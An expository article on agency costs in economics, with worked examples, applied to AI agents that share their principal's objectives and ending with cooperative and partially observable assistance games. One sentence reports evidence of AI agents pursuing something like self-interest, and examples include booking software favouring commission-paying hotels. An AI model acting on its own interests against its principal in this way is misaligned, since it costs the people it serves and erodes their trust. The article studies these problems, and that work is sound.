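# Agency costs when a machine agent shares its principal's objectives

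## Principals, agents and agency costs

Agency costs are the expenses and losses that arise when one party, the principal, has another party, the agent, decide or act on its behalf. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s, mostly to explain how companies fare when their owners hire managers to run them. They usually trace the costs to a conflict of interest. For example, shareholders want profit, while a manager may also want a large office and a quiet life. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on one of the theory's founders, says the central idea of his work is that people pursue their own objectives, and that the conflicts between them impose costs on organisations. A machine need not have interests of its own in this sense. If its objectives were exactly its principal's, the costs might vanish, but whether they would depends on some fairly exact definitions.

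### A doctor and a booking agent

When a patient asks a doctor to choose a treatment, she is the principal and the doctor is her agent. She goes to the doctor because the doctor knows more. Arrow (1984) points out in *The Economics of Agency* that, for the same reason, she cannot check whether the doctor has been as diligent as possible. She cannot tell from the result either, since good treatment sometimes fails and patients sometimes recover despite bad treatment.

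*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a person who tells an AI agent to arrange an overseas holiday. The agent is a language model with access to search engines, booking sites and means of payment. It has to research destinations, choose one that fits the traveller's tastes and budget, book flights and rooms, and handle the visa. The traveller sees an itinerary and a bill, but not the flights that the agent passed over. The agent has the timetables, but it has no record that she dreads night flights unless she mentions it.

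In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), the economist Stephen Ross defines agency as any relationship in which one party acts for another in some domain of decisions, and both cases fit this definition. The law defines agency more narrowly. Kolt notes that the standard American restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, rather than as agents.

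Arrow distinguishes hidden action from hidden information. A hidden action is something the agent does that the principal cannot observe. The usual example is effort, such as a doctor's diligence or a tenant farmer's work. Chance must also affect the outcome, because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the result. Hidden information is something only one side knows, and in Arrow's examples that side is the agent. Factory managers in a planned economy know their plant's capacity better than the planners do, and they have a reason to understate it, because low targets are easier to meet. The principal may then see every action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. With machine agents, the principal often has hidden information too, since the traveller knows her own tastes and the software has to infer them.

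Economists often call the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection. Those names come from insurance, and Arrow thought they fit only special cases.

### The three components

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic definition of agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on observing and steering the agent, including through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, for instance by paying for an outside audit or accepting contractual limits on his powers. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses, despite monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal.

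Suppose a shop would earn its owner 1,000 a week if its manager always took the decisions that were best for her. Without any checks, his decisions bring in 850. If she spends 30 on stock checks and he spends 10 on an audit of his books, his decisions improve and earnings rise to 940 before those two expenses. The agency cost is the 40 spent plus the remaining loss of 60, or 100 in total. Without any checks it would have been 150, so the 40 was worth spending. If preventing the last 60 of loss would take another 90 of checking, the owner does better to accept the loss, which is why some residual loss usually remains.

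Jensen and Meckling explain why decisions diverge by starting with a manager who owns the whole firm and so bears the full cost of every comfort he buys with its money. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, each dollar the firm spends costs him only 95 cents. Suppose an office refurbishment costs the firm $10,000 and is worth $9,700 to him. He would decline it as sole owner, but with 95 percent of the shares he bears only $9,500 of the cost, so he goes ahead.

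The firm's value falls by $10,000, which is Jensen and Meckling's measure of residual loss. They also prove that the seller bears all of this loss if buyers anticipate it. Here the buyers would pay $500 less for their 5 percent, and the manager would lose the other $9,500 on the shares he keeps. In return he gets an office worth $9,700 to him, so he is $300 worse off than if he could have committed to going without it. He would pay up to $300 for a bond that committed him. Jensen and Meckling add that such comforts are probably not the main problem. A manager with a smaller stake also has less reason to look for new ventures, and that may cost the firm more.

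Later summaries often include a cause in the definition of residual loss. TheoryHub's *Agency Costs*, an entry in an online reference work on academic theories, describes the loss as "due to divergence of interests". Jensen and Meckling define it by the divergence between the agent's decisions and those that would maximise the principal's welfare. The two definitions are equivalent for the manager and his office, but they differ for an agent that wants exactly what its principal wants, because its decisions can still go wrong through ignorance. Jensen and Meckling also remark that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including the writing of their own article. They connect this with shirking in teams, which is a conflict of interest, so it would be a stretch to read the remark as a point about ignorance.

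### Loss compared with what?

A positive agency cost does not prove waste. Jensen and Meckling argue that the arrangement is inefficient only when compared with a world in which agents comply at no cost, and they liken the complaint to regretting that iron ore is scarce. Any figure for residual loss therefore depends on the benchmark chosen. Jensen and Meckling use the value of the firm when its manager owns all of it. This manager has the same knowledge and differs only in having a larger stake, so differences in information do not affect the comparison.

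When the principal and agent know different things, there are two natural benchmarks. One is the payoff the principal would have achieved by deciding alone with only her own knowledge. The other, the pooled-information benchmark, is the payoff if a single decision-maker knew everything either of them knows.

The booking agent can illustrate the difference, again with invented figures. The traveller needs a hotel in a city with two districts and two hotels in each. The right district is worth 40 to her and a quiet hotel is worth 60. Only she knows which district suits her, and only the software has data on which hotel in each district is noisy from building work. Without the relevant information, either has an even chance of guessing right. The software's objectives are exactly the same as hers.

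- If she chooses alone, she can expect 40 + 30 = 70.
- If the software chooses without asking her, she can expect 20 + 60 = 80.
- With all the information in one place, she would get 40 + 60 = 100.

Delegation leaves her 10 better off than deciding alone but 20 short of the pooled-information benchmark, even though there is no conflict of interest in the example. Where objectives agree, the comparison with the benchmark is more useful because it counts everything that better communication could still recover. It is also demanding, because it ignores the time that communication takes. A single question from the software would close the gap, but if answering it took up time worth more than 20 to her, the 80 would be the best she could get. From here on, residual loss means the shortfall from the pooled-information benchmark.

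### What counts as sharing objectives

A principal and an agent share objectives if they rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same way. Ranking the outcomes alike is not enough, because they can still disagree about gambles. Suppose a traveller values a failed trip at 0, an ordinary one at 50 and a splendid one at 100, while her agent values them at 0, 70 and 100. They rank the three trips in the same order, but they disagree about whether to give up a certain ordinary trip for a 60 percent chance of a splendid one and a 40 percent chance of a failed one. The traveller prefers the gamble and the agent prefers the ordinary trip, because the gamble is worth 60 on average to each of them, which is more than her 50 for an ordinary trip but less than the agent's 70.

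Numbers of this kind make up a utility function: they represent a person's preferences in such a way that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Two utility functions U and G rank all gambles alike exactly when

U = aG + b, with a greater than zero.

Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Their zeros and degree sizes differ, but whichever of two places has the higher average temperature on one scale also has it on the other. Ross applies the condition to what each side receives after the agent takes a fee. If the venture pays w and the fee is f, the condition is U(w − f) = aG(f) + b. When it holds, the agent always chooses the act the principal most wants. For this result, Ross assumes that both sides assign the same probabilities to events. If they don't, they can choose differently even with the same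 utility function.

Two agents can follow the same formula and still have different objectives if the formula refers to whoever is following it. For example, two copies of a trading program might each be instructed to maximise the balance of their own account. Their code is identical, but the first copy ranks highest the outcome in which it gets 10 and the second gets nothing, while the second copy ranks that outcome lowest. Two agents that each maximise "my own reward" also have different objectives, and they may be rivals.

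The other is a share of the proceeds. It brings the two sides' interests closer, but they can still differ, as with the 95 percent owner, who shares the profit but has the office to himself. They may also differ in their attitudes to risk. A salesman on half the takings, with rent to pay, may turn down a gamble that his rich employer would accept at the same odds. Ross worked out when a fee can bring about full agreement and also divide the risk efficiently, so that no other division would help one side without hurting the other. The fee has to be linear, meaning a fixed sum plus a constant fraction of the payoff. Each side's risk tolerance must also be a linear function of wealth, with the same slope for both. Ross calls this class of cases important but very limited.

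### How much the agent may do alone

Autonomy is the set of decisions that an agent can carry out without the principal's approval. Fama and Jensen (1983) divide decisions into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They hypothesise that organisations run by people who do not bear the financial risk survive partly by separating ratification and monitoring from initiation and implementation. Roughly, a machine agent has more autonomy when the principal keeps less of the ratification for herself.

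| Autonomy | What the principal approves | The hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Advising only | Everything; she also acts herself | The software lists hotels and she books one |
| Acting after approval | Each action before it happens | The software books once she agrees |
| Acting alone in some cases | Whatever falls outside an agreed set | The software books rooms under $200 and asks about the rest |
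| Acting alone always | Nothing, though she may check later | The software books and sends her the bill |

An agent can move along this scale while its objectives stay the same. AutoGPT, an early agent program from 2023, needed the user's consent for certain actions, and Kolt reports that its developers meant to relax the requirement as the project progressed. Vague instructions can also leave a lot for the agent to decide. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to market to them, so the agent makes those choices unless it has to ask first.

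Limiting an agent's autonomy also creates agency costs. Jensen and Meckling count contractual limits on a manager's powers as a bonding cost, because the limits that stop him from doing harm also stop him from taking some profitable opportunities.

### What changes when the agent is a machine

Much of the economic theory concerns pay. In Ross's version the principal must choose a fee schedule, and Arrow's typical hidden action is effort that the agent would rather not make. A machine earns no wage and has no leisure to protect. Its running costs are the price of the service and don't motivate it, so bonuses and fines have no obvious way to influence it. Engineers could perhaps build a machine that responded to payment because it cared about its own resources. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to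 solve.

Kolt also argues that the problem with AI agents is often their competence rather than their motivation, as when a customer service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation. This fairly describes many failures, but it does not rule out conflict. In early 2025, Kolt himself saw limited but growing evidence of AI agents pursuing something like self-interest.

A machine's objectives come from its design and training, and whether these can give it the principal's own objectives is a hard question. If they could, the machine would have no equivalent of the manager's new office or the farmer's idle afternoon, which is why the claim that a shared utility function removes agency costs is appealing. The traveller's software fully shared the traveller's objectives, but its choice still fell 20 short of what the two could have achieved by pooling their information.

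## The claim that a shared utility function removes agency costs

An agent that wants exactly what its principal wants causes no agency costs if several other conditions also hold. With those conditions stated, the claim is a theorem with a short proof. Most disagreement is about whether real agents, human or machine, meet the conditions.

### The proposition and its proof

Suppose a principal hands a decision to an agent. Let x stand for an option, s for the relevant facts, which may be uncertain, and U(x, s) for the principal's utility if the agent chooses x and the facts are s. Let I stand for everything the two of them know between them. The pooled-information benchmark is then

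V = E[ max over x of E( U(x, s) | I ) ].

The inner expectation is an option's average utility given what the two know. The benchmark decision-maker picks the option with the highest average, and the outer expectation averages that highest value over everything the two might turn out to know.

The proposition is that delegation gives the principal V, with nothing spent on monitoring or bonding, under these assumptions:

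1. The agent has the principal's utility function, or a positive affine transformation of it.
2. The agent has the principal's beliefs, so that with the same information they would assign the same probabilities to the facts.
3. The agent knows at least everything the principal knows that bears on the decision.
4. The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, given what it knows.
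5. The agent has the same options as the benchmark decision-maker.
6. The principal need not act herself, so the outcome depends only on the agent's choice and the facts.

In the proof, the agent has its own information and all of the principal's, which together make up I. Since it shares her beliefs, it assigns the same probabilities to the facts as the benchmark decision-maker would. Since it shares her utility function, the option with the highest expected utility for the agent also has the highest expected utility for her. The agent has that option available and chooses it. Nothing she does changes the outcome, so her expected utility is V and the residual loss is zero. Checks and guarantees could not raise her expected utility, so she does best to spend nothing on them, and the agency cost is zero. If two options tie for the agent, they also tie for her, so it does not matter which one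 the agent picks.

The proof does not require the principal to see what the agent does or understand its reasons. If the doctor in Arrow's example cared about his patient's health exactly as she does, and about nothing else, he would work just as hard unobserved. The proof also holds when the agent knows far more than the principal, because the extra knowledge raises the benchmark and her payoff by the same amount.

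The traveller's hotel booking shows how each assumption can fail. Her software fell 20 short of the benchmark because it did not know which district suited her. Once it knows, it books the quiet hotel in the right district and she gets the full 100. But it could also fall short in these ways:

- It prefers hotels that pay it a commission.
- It reads the same notices about building work as she does and draws a different conclusion about when the work will end.
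- It makes a mistake in comparing the noise data.
- The best hotel takes bookings only by telephone, and the software cannot make calls.
- She has to arrange a taxi before she learns which hotel it has booked.

The assumptions are sufficient together, but a particular case may not need all of them. If only one district has vacancies, the software does not need her opinion of the other district.

The proposition also assumes that U depends on the option and the facts but not on who chooses, so it leaves out any pleasure the traveller takes in planning her own trip. She must also know that the assumptions hold. If she doubts that the software shares her objectives, she has a reason to check it even when it is faultless, and that checking is a monitoring cost.

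### Conflict without hidden information

Delegation can also be free of loss even when the agent wants something quite different from the principal. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that if such an agent had no private information, the principal could offer a contract that controlled him perfectly, and he would do exactly what she would have done herself.

The manager who sold 5 percent of his firm went ahead with the office refurbishment only because the other shareholders bore $500 of its cost. If they can see every bill, their contract with him can require him to pay that $500 for going ahead. He then bears the full cost, so he declines the refurbishment, and neither he nor the firm loses anything.

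This argument requires a court as well as an informed principal. Laffont and Martimort assume that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a benevolent court enforces it. They treat separately the case of nonverifiability, in which both sides know what happened but no court can observe it. A clause against needlessly luxurious offices might fail for this reason, even if everyone in the building can see that the offices are luxurious.

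Laffont and Martimort conclude that conflicting objectives and decentralised information are the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. The classical agency loss arises only when both are present. A better-informed agent has no reason to misuse what it knows if it shares the principal's objectives, and a contract can remove the agent's reason to pursue its own ends if the principal and the court can see everything relevant.

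Other losses can arise from differences in information alone. Laffont and Martimort mention the older theory of teams, which Marschak and Radner set out in a 1972 book. The members of a team have identical objectives but know different things, and the problem is to manage the flow of information so that they coordinate their actions. The traveller's loss of 20 is of this kind.

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that a conflict of values is neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem. He takes the claim that it isn't sufficient from Laffont and Martimort. To show that it isn't necessary, he describes a game in which the principal chooses a number and the agent has to guess it, and both receive a payoff only if the guess is right. With ten numbers and a payoff of 1, the expected payoff is 0.1. This is 0.9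 below the benchmark of 1, even though the principal and agent have identical objectives, and the principal could eliminate the loss by telling the agent the number.

LaCroix concludes that principal-agent problems are fundamentally about information, and that conflicting values only make them worse. This fits the guessing game but not the example of the manager's office, where shared objectives would have prevented the loss as surely as making the bills visible. So there is no good reason to call either information or values more fundamental.

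### What happens as the conflict shrinks

Few agents share their principal's objectives exactly, so it matters how fast the loss falls as the objectives get closer. Economists usually study this question with a model of advice that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982.

Suppose a marketing manager knows the advertising budget s, on a scale from 0 to 1, that is ideal for his employer. She knows only that every value is equally likely. If she sets a budget y, her loss is (y − s)². The manager prefers a slightly larger budget, s + b, so his loss is (y − s − b)². The bias b measures the conflict between them. He can send her a message about s, which economists call cheap talk because he can say anything without penalty and she cannot verify it.

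Exact reports cannot be credible when b is above zero. If she believed them, he would add b to the true figure, s. She would learn to subtract it, and he would then exaggerate further. Vaguer messages can still be credible. The scale divides into N intervals, he tells her which interval contains s, and she sets the budget at the midpoint of that interval.

For this to be stable, a manager whose s lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must not care which one he names. Call the boundary c, the length of the interval below it w and the length of the one above it v. His ideal budget, c + b, must be equally far from the two midpoints, c − w/2 and c + v/2. This gives v = w + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The lengths have to add up to 1, and the shortest has to be greater than zero. N intervals therefore fit only if

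2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Within an interval of length w, her average loss is w²/12. The chance that s falls in that interval is w, so it contributes w³/12 to her expected loss. Adding up all N intervals gives

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with N equal intervals. The second is the extra amount she loses because bias makes the intervals unequal. She does best with the largest N that fits.

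She could instead let the manager set the budget. He would always choose s + b, so she would lose b². Wouter Dessein compared the two arrangements in a 2002 paper.

If b = 0.1, two intervals fit because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than 1, but three do not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The intervals run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, so she sets a budget of either 0.15 or 0.65. Her expected loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031, which is about three times the 0.01 she would lose from the manager's bias if he decided.

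| Bias b | Largest N | Her loss if she decides on his advice | Her loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of 0.3, his advice carries no information, and she does slightly better by setting the budget at 0.5 than by delegating. Once the bias is small enough for advice to carry any information, delegation is always better in this model, because N is then at least 2 and the second term of the formula is at least b², the loss from delegation. When the bias is very small, her loss from acting on advice is close to b/3. Cutting the bias to a tenth therefore cuts that loss to about a tenth, but it cuts the loss from delegation to a hundredth.

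An agent with nearly the right objectives is thus worth much more as a decision-maker than as an adviser. The exact figures depend on the assumptions that losses are quadratic and s is evenly distributed. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives a more general form of Dessein's result, that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

When b = 0, the manager chooses s and the principal loses nothing, as the proposition predicts. The assumption about knowledge holds automatically here because the manager knows everything the principal knows. It may not hold when both have private information.

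Advice can also be perfect at b = 0, since there is no limit on the number of intervals and the manager can report s exactly. But at every level of bias, including zero, there is another equilibrium in which his messages carry no information and she ignores them. She then loses 1/12, or 0.083, and neither can do better by changing behaviour alone. Shared objectives give both a reason to agree on what the messages mean, but they still have to reach that agreement. LaCroix makes the broader claim that robust alignment of values requires linguistic communication.

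An unbiased adviser may also be unable to communicate everything relevant. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, describe a cheap-talk model by Huang and Ouyang in which AI advisers have no bias, unlike human ones, but have difficulty codifying soft information, roughly the knowledge that people pick up from experience and don't write down. A company choosing between the two has to weigh a loss from bias against a loss from missing information.

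### Machines without interests of their own

Scholars of corporate governance have debated a version of the claim since the late 2010s. *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2020) collects the optimistic arguments and then argues against them. Assaf Hamdani and colleagues suggested in 2018 that algorithms may eventually make better governance decisions than people, on average, partly because of their "lack of side interests". A board might then have little monitoring left to do beyond choosing the algorithms.

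David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, focused more on information. He imagined companies recording their ordinary transactions on a public blockchain, a shared database that is very hard to alter. Anyone could then draw up a company's accounts at any time, without waiting for its managers or auditors. On the classical account, agency costs would disappear if either Hamdani's approach removed the conflict of interest or Yermack's removed the hidden information.

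An agent with no side interests may still not share the principal's objectives. A coin has no side interests, but if the traveller let coin tosses choose among the four hotels, she could expect 20 + 30 = 50, less than the 70 she would get by choosing for herself. LaCroix also starts from the premise that machines have no objectives of their own, but he is less hopeful because people have to define a machine's objectives and may define the wrong ones. Moro-Visconti, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a New Stakeholding Agent?*, likewise grants that AI lacks human intent but warns that its decisions can still be biased and opaque.

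Enriques and Zetzsche are more concerned with whose objectives the machine would serve. They accuse the optimists of a "tech nirvana fallacy", which is comparing a perfect, hypothetical machine with real, fallible people. The name adapts the economist Harold Demsetz's 1969 criticism of comparisons between real markets and ideal ones. Their key question is whether the person who selects or controls a firm's technology has a conflict of interest, because they think the technology will reflect it.

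Suppose the manager installs purchasing software that shares his utility function exactly. It approves the refurbishment of his office, just as he did. The software causes no agency cost between itself and the manager, but the firm loses as much value as before. Enriques and Zetzsche's objection therefore does not refute the proposition. They deny that shareholders will get a machine with the shareholders' objectives while managers choose the machine.

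Enriques and Zetzsche also doubt that technology will make everything visible. The American bank Wells Fargo admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge. They note that the signs of this fraud were in the retail sales department's records. The board's software could have detected it only with access to those records, and someone in the firm decides what such software can access. They recommend that board committees oversee the technology and that the law require companies to disclose how they govern it.

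Often the firm does not fully control the software either. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes a "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to an AI system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The organisation can change its instructions to the system, but it cannot undo the vendor's training in values such as honesty and harm avoidance.

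Park tested the effect of this training by comparing versions of Llama, Meta's language model, from before and after it. In 20 business dilemmas, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. In a separate ranking task, training changed how the model prioritised stakeholders, such as customers or shareholders, but did not make it neutral. A machine without interests of its own can still favour some people's interests over others'. The results do not cover organisations that run their own models and control the training.

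Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, are more sympathetic to the optimists. They argue that automated decision processes "do not lack fidelity", so the agency costs of those decisions should fall. But people still have to set up and test the systems, which creates new discretion and new agency costs. Armour and Eidenmüller think this does more than move the costs from one place to another, because fewer people make decisions and each decision has wider effects. If a pricing algorithm replaces a hundred sales managers, for example, no manager can shade prices to earn a bonus, but whoever chooses the algorithm's training data can distort every price at once.

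A machine with no conflict of interest can even raise the agency costs between people. Ferreira and Li show how in a model of a chief executive and her board. The executive has to find a deal and then assess whether it is worth making, which she may not be able to do. The board can help, but asking for help suggests that she is not very able and makes the board more likely to replace her. Shareholders therefore choose a somewhat friendly board, which will sometimes keep her even when a better replacement is available, so that she is willing to ask for help.

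Ferreira and Li then give the executive an AI system that she can consult privately and at almost no cost. The system has no aims of its own and solves some of the problems she cannot. The better it is at this, the less she needs the board, so shareholders have to make the board even friendlier so that she keeps consulting it. They also pay her less because her job is safer. The lower pay exactly offsets the benefit of the extra security, leaving her no better off. The firm loses value because it keeps weak executives for longer.

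The result depends on how the executive uses the system. If the system improves her own skill instead of solving problems on its own, the board still becomes friendlier and her pay still falls, but overall welfare rises. Giving directors AI as well weakens the effects on monitoring and pay, and reverses them only if the technology helps directors much more than executives. Ferreira and Li derive these results from theory and do not test them on real boards. They also describe a model by Chen and Han with a more direct mechanism, in which AI gives biased executives more detailed information and so more room to make biased decisions.

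These objections all depend on people keeping some control. In *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, a short summary of their article, Enriques and Zetzsche concede that the core problems of corporate governance may be solved once humans hand control of companies to machines, but add that humans will by then have more pressing worries.

Armour and Eidenmüller consider a more modest version, a subsidiary with one narrow function and no human directors. In 2020 they thought that technology little better than what already existed might be enough to run one. Internal control in such a company is automated from the outset, and the concern shifts to outsiders, whom the algorithm might harm by acting unlawfully. A parent company could even want such a subsidiary as a way to avoid liability. An algorithm that shared its owners' objectives perfectly would not protect these outsiders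 if the owners did not care about them. The outsiders' losses would not count as agency costs, because the algorithm was never acting on their behalf.

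## How incomplete information is modelled

The traveller's software booked a hotel without knowing which district suited her. Game theorists call this incomplete information: at least one player does not know something about the game itself, such as the payoffs or what another player knows. Information is imperfect when a player must move without seeing every earlier move. Poker players know the rules and the value of the pot but not how the cards were dealt, so their information is complete but imperfect. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, each bidder knows what the painting is worth to her but not what it is worth to her rivals, so their information is incomplete. In Arrow's terms, hidden actions create imperfect information and hidden information creates incomplete information.

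Incomplete information is awkward to analyse because each party must form beliefs about the other's beliefs. The software's best booking depends on its beliefs about the traveller's taste. What she should tell it depends on what she thinks it already believes, and how it should read her message depends on what it believes she thinks.

### Types and a common prior

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way to stop this regress. He turned incomplete information into imperfect information by adding an imaginary move by chance at the start of the game. The result is a Bayesian game, and building one takes four steps:

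1. The modeller lists the possible types of each player. A type is a player's private information. Econlib, an online economics library, describes it as a set of preferences together with the probabilities that the player assigns to the other players' types.
2. Chance draws one combination of types from a probability distribution that every player knows, the common prior.
3. Each player learns her own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the others' types now are.
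4. Each player follows a strategy, which is a rule that gives an action for every type she might have been.

The players now cannot fully observe the first move, which is made by chance, but this is the only information they lack. Game theorists already knew how to analyse games in which some players cannot see certain moves.

Suppose the booking software holds a marketing profile that labels the traveller either a business customer or a tourist. She has never seen the label. With invented figures, the common prior might be:

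| | Label: business | Label: tourist |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the business district | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| She wants the old town | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Bayes' rule divides the probability of a combination by the total probability of what the player has seen. If the label is "business", the software gives the business district a probability of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the label is "tourist", it gives that district 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. A traveller who wants the old town can use the same table to work out that the label is "business" with probability 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. There is therefore a 0.4 chance that the software assigns the wrong district the higher probability. The table determines what each player believes and what each believes about the other's beliefs.

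The software has two possible types and chooses between two districts, so it has four strategies. The best is to follow the label, which picks the right district with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The right district is worth 40 to the principal, so following the label yields 28 on average, compared with 20 from guessing. Her loss relative to the pooled-information benchmark falls from 20 to 12.

A player's strategy has to cover types she does not have, because the other player doesn't know which type she is. If the traveller says nothing, what the software can learn from her silence depends on what she would have said had she wanted the other district.

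### What the assumptions buy

With a common prior, players disagree only because they have different information. The prior also gives two players with the same utility function a single expected payoff to maximise. If the traveller and her software had different priors, the pooled-information benchmark would no longer have one value. Defenders of the assumption argue that apparent differences in priors come from differences in information that the model omits. This is plausible for two people with similar experience, but less so for a person and a program whose starting probabilities come from its training data.

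Modellers usually also assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player can then work out what the other would do in every situation and draw conclusions from what the other actually does. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that types can in principle represent every consistent hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. This requires a huge set of types, but most applied models use only a few.

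Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows how much can depend on common knowledge. Two players do best if both choose A in the usual state of the world and both choose B in a rarer one, which only the first player can detect. In the rarer state her computer sends a message, the other computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. A player who chooses B alone loses more than she would gain from successful coordination. In any equilibrium where the first player chooses A in the usual state, neither player ever chooses B, however many messages get through.

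In Rubinstein's game, a player who stays with A is safe while one who chooses B alone loses, so the players do not share a payoff. If they shared every gain and loss, they could agree that the second player should choose B after a single message, and they would fail to coordinate only when that message got lost. At least in this game, players with shared objectives can manage without common knowledge of the state if they have agreed on a plan.

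### Teams

Marschak and Radner's theory of teams covers Bayesian games in which every player has the same payoff. Nobody in a team needs a reward for telling the truth or working hard, but the team still has to settle who observes what, who decides, and which messages are worth sending.

Incomplete information can cause a loss even when the agent shares the principal's objective, as in this invented example. The right action is x + y. The principal sees only x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees only y and chooses an action a, and both lose (a − x − y)². If the principal sends no message, the agent's best choice is y + 1/2, because the mean of x is 1/2. The expected loss is then the variance of x, which is 1/12.

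Now let the principal send one bit, meaning one of two possible messages. She reports whether x is above or below 1/2, and the agent chooses y + 3/4 or y + 1/4. The agent's remaining uncertainty covers an interval half as long. Variance falls with the square of the length, so the loss drops to 1/48. With k possible messages, the best plan is to divide the scale into k equal intervals, and the loss is

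1/(12k²).

This is also the first term in the formula for a biased manager's advice, but no bias limits how many messages a team can use. Its members may still have little time or attention to spare. If each bit costs 0.01, the team faces these losses:

| Bits sent | Possible messages | Loss from the action | Loss plus cost of the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0308 |
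| 2 | 4 | 0.0052 | 0.0252 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0013 | 0.0313 |

The team should stop at two bits. The 0.02 spent on messages is a monitoring cost, because the messages steer the agent, and the other 0.0052 is residual loss. The agency cost is positive even though both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

### Assistance games

The principal in the example could report x directly, as accurately as her budget for messages allowed. People often can't state their preferences so easily, and a machine may have to infer them from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for doing this, an algorithm observes someone's behaviour, assumes that it is close to optimal, and infers what reward the person is pursuing.

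*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to align a machine with a person. The first is that a robot that copied a person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by making the person's reward the robot's fixed objective. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate.

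Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot with these parts:

- a set of world states, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions
- a set of possible reward parameters, whose true value θ only the human sees
- a reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, actions and θ
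- a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

Chance draws the starting state and θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. In Harsanyi's terms, θ is the human's type, and the robot has only one type. This game is the original form of what researchers now call an assistance game.

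Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which the agents are people with their own desires. They write that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", because designers who knew the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This is true inside the model, where the robot's payoff equals the human's by definition.

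### Teaching at a small cost

An example from the same article shows how the game differs from passive observation. A human and a robot make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who considers only her own output makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she had made one of each and the robot had understood what she meant, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

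Comparing totals gives the best pair of rules. Two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each item from her and 50 of each from the robot are worth 51. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5.

These numbers give an average total of 69.00 for the two without deliberate teaching and 69.27 with the best pair of rules. A robot that knew θ would bring the total to 69.28, the pooled-information benchmark. Teaching cuts the residual loss from about 0.28 to less than 0.01, although the human can teach with only three possible actions.

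Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation in which a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were rewarding. For each of 500 randomly chosen reward functions, they compared a demonstrator that simply collected the most reward with one that chose an informative route. The reward-collecting demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The informative one visited several good areas, and the robot then performed better on its own. Both demonstrators were algorithms, and the informative one knew how the robot learned, so the experiment shows how much teaching can help but not how well people would teach.

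### When both sides hold private information

The hotel booking does not fit this model, because the software knew which hotels were noisy and the traveller did not. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general version that allows for this. A partially observable assistance game keeps all the parts listed above and adds two more: a set of possible observations for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and the two actions. Neither player necessarily sees the state itself. The human still knows θ, and both players still receive the same reward.

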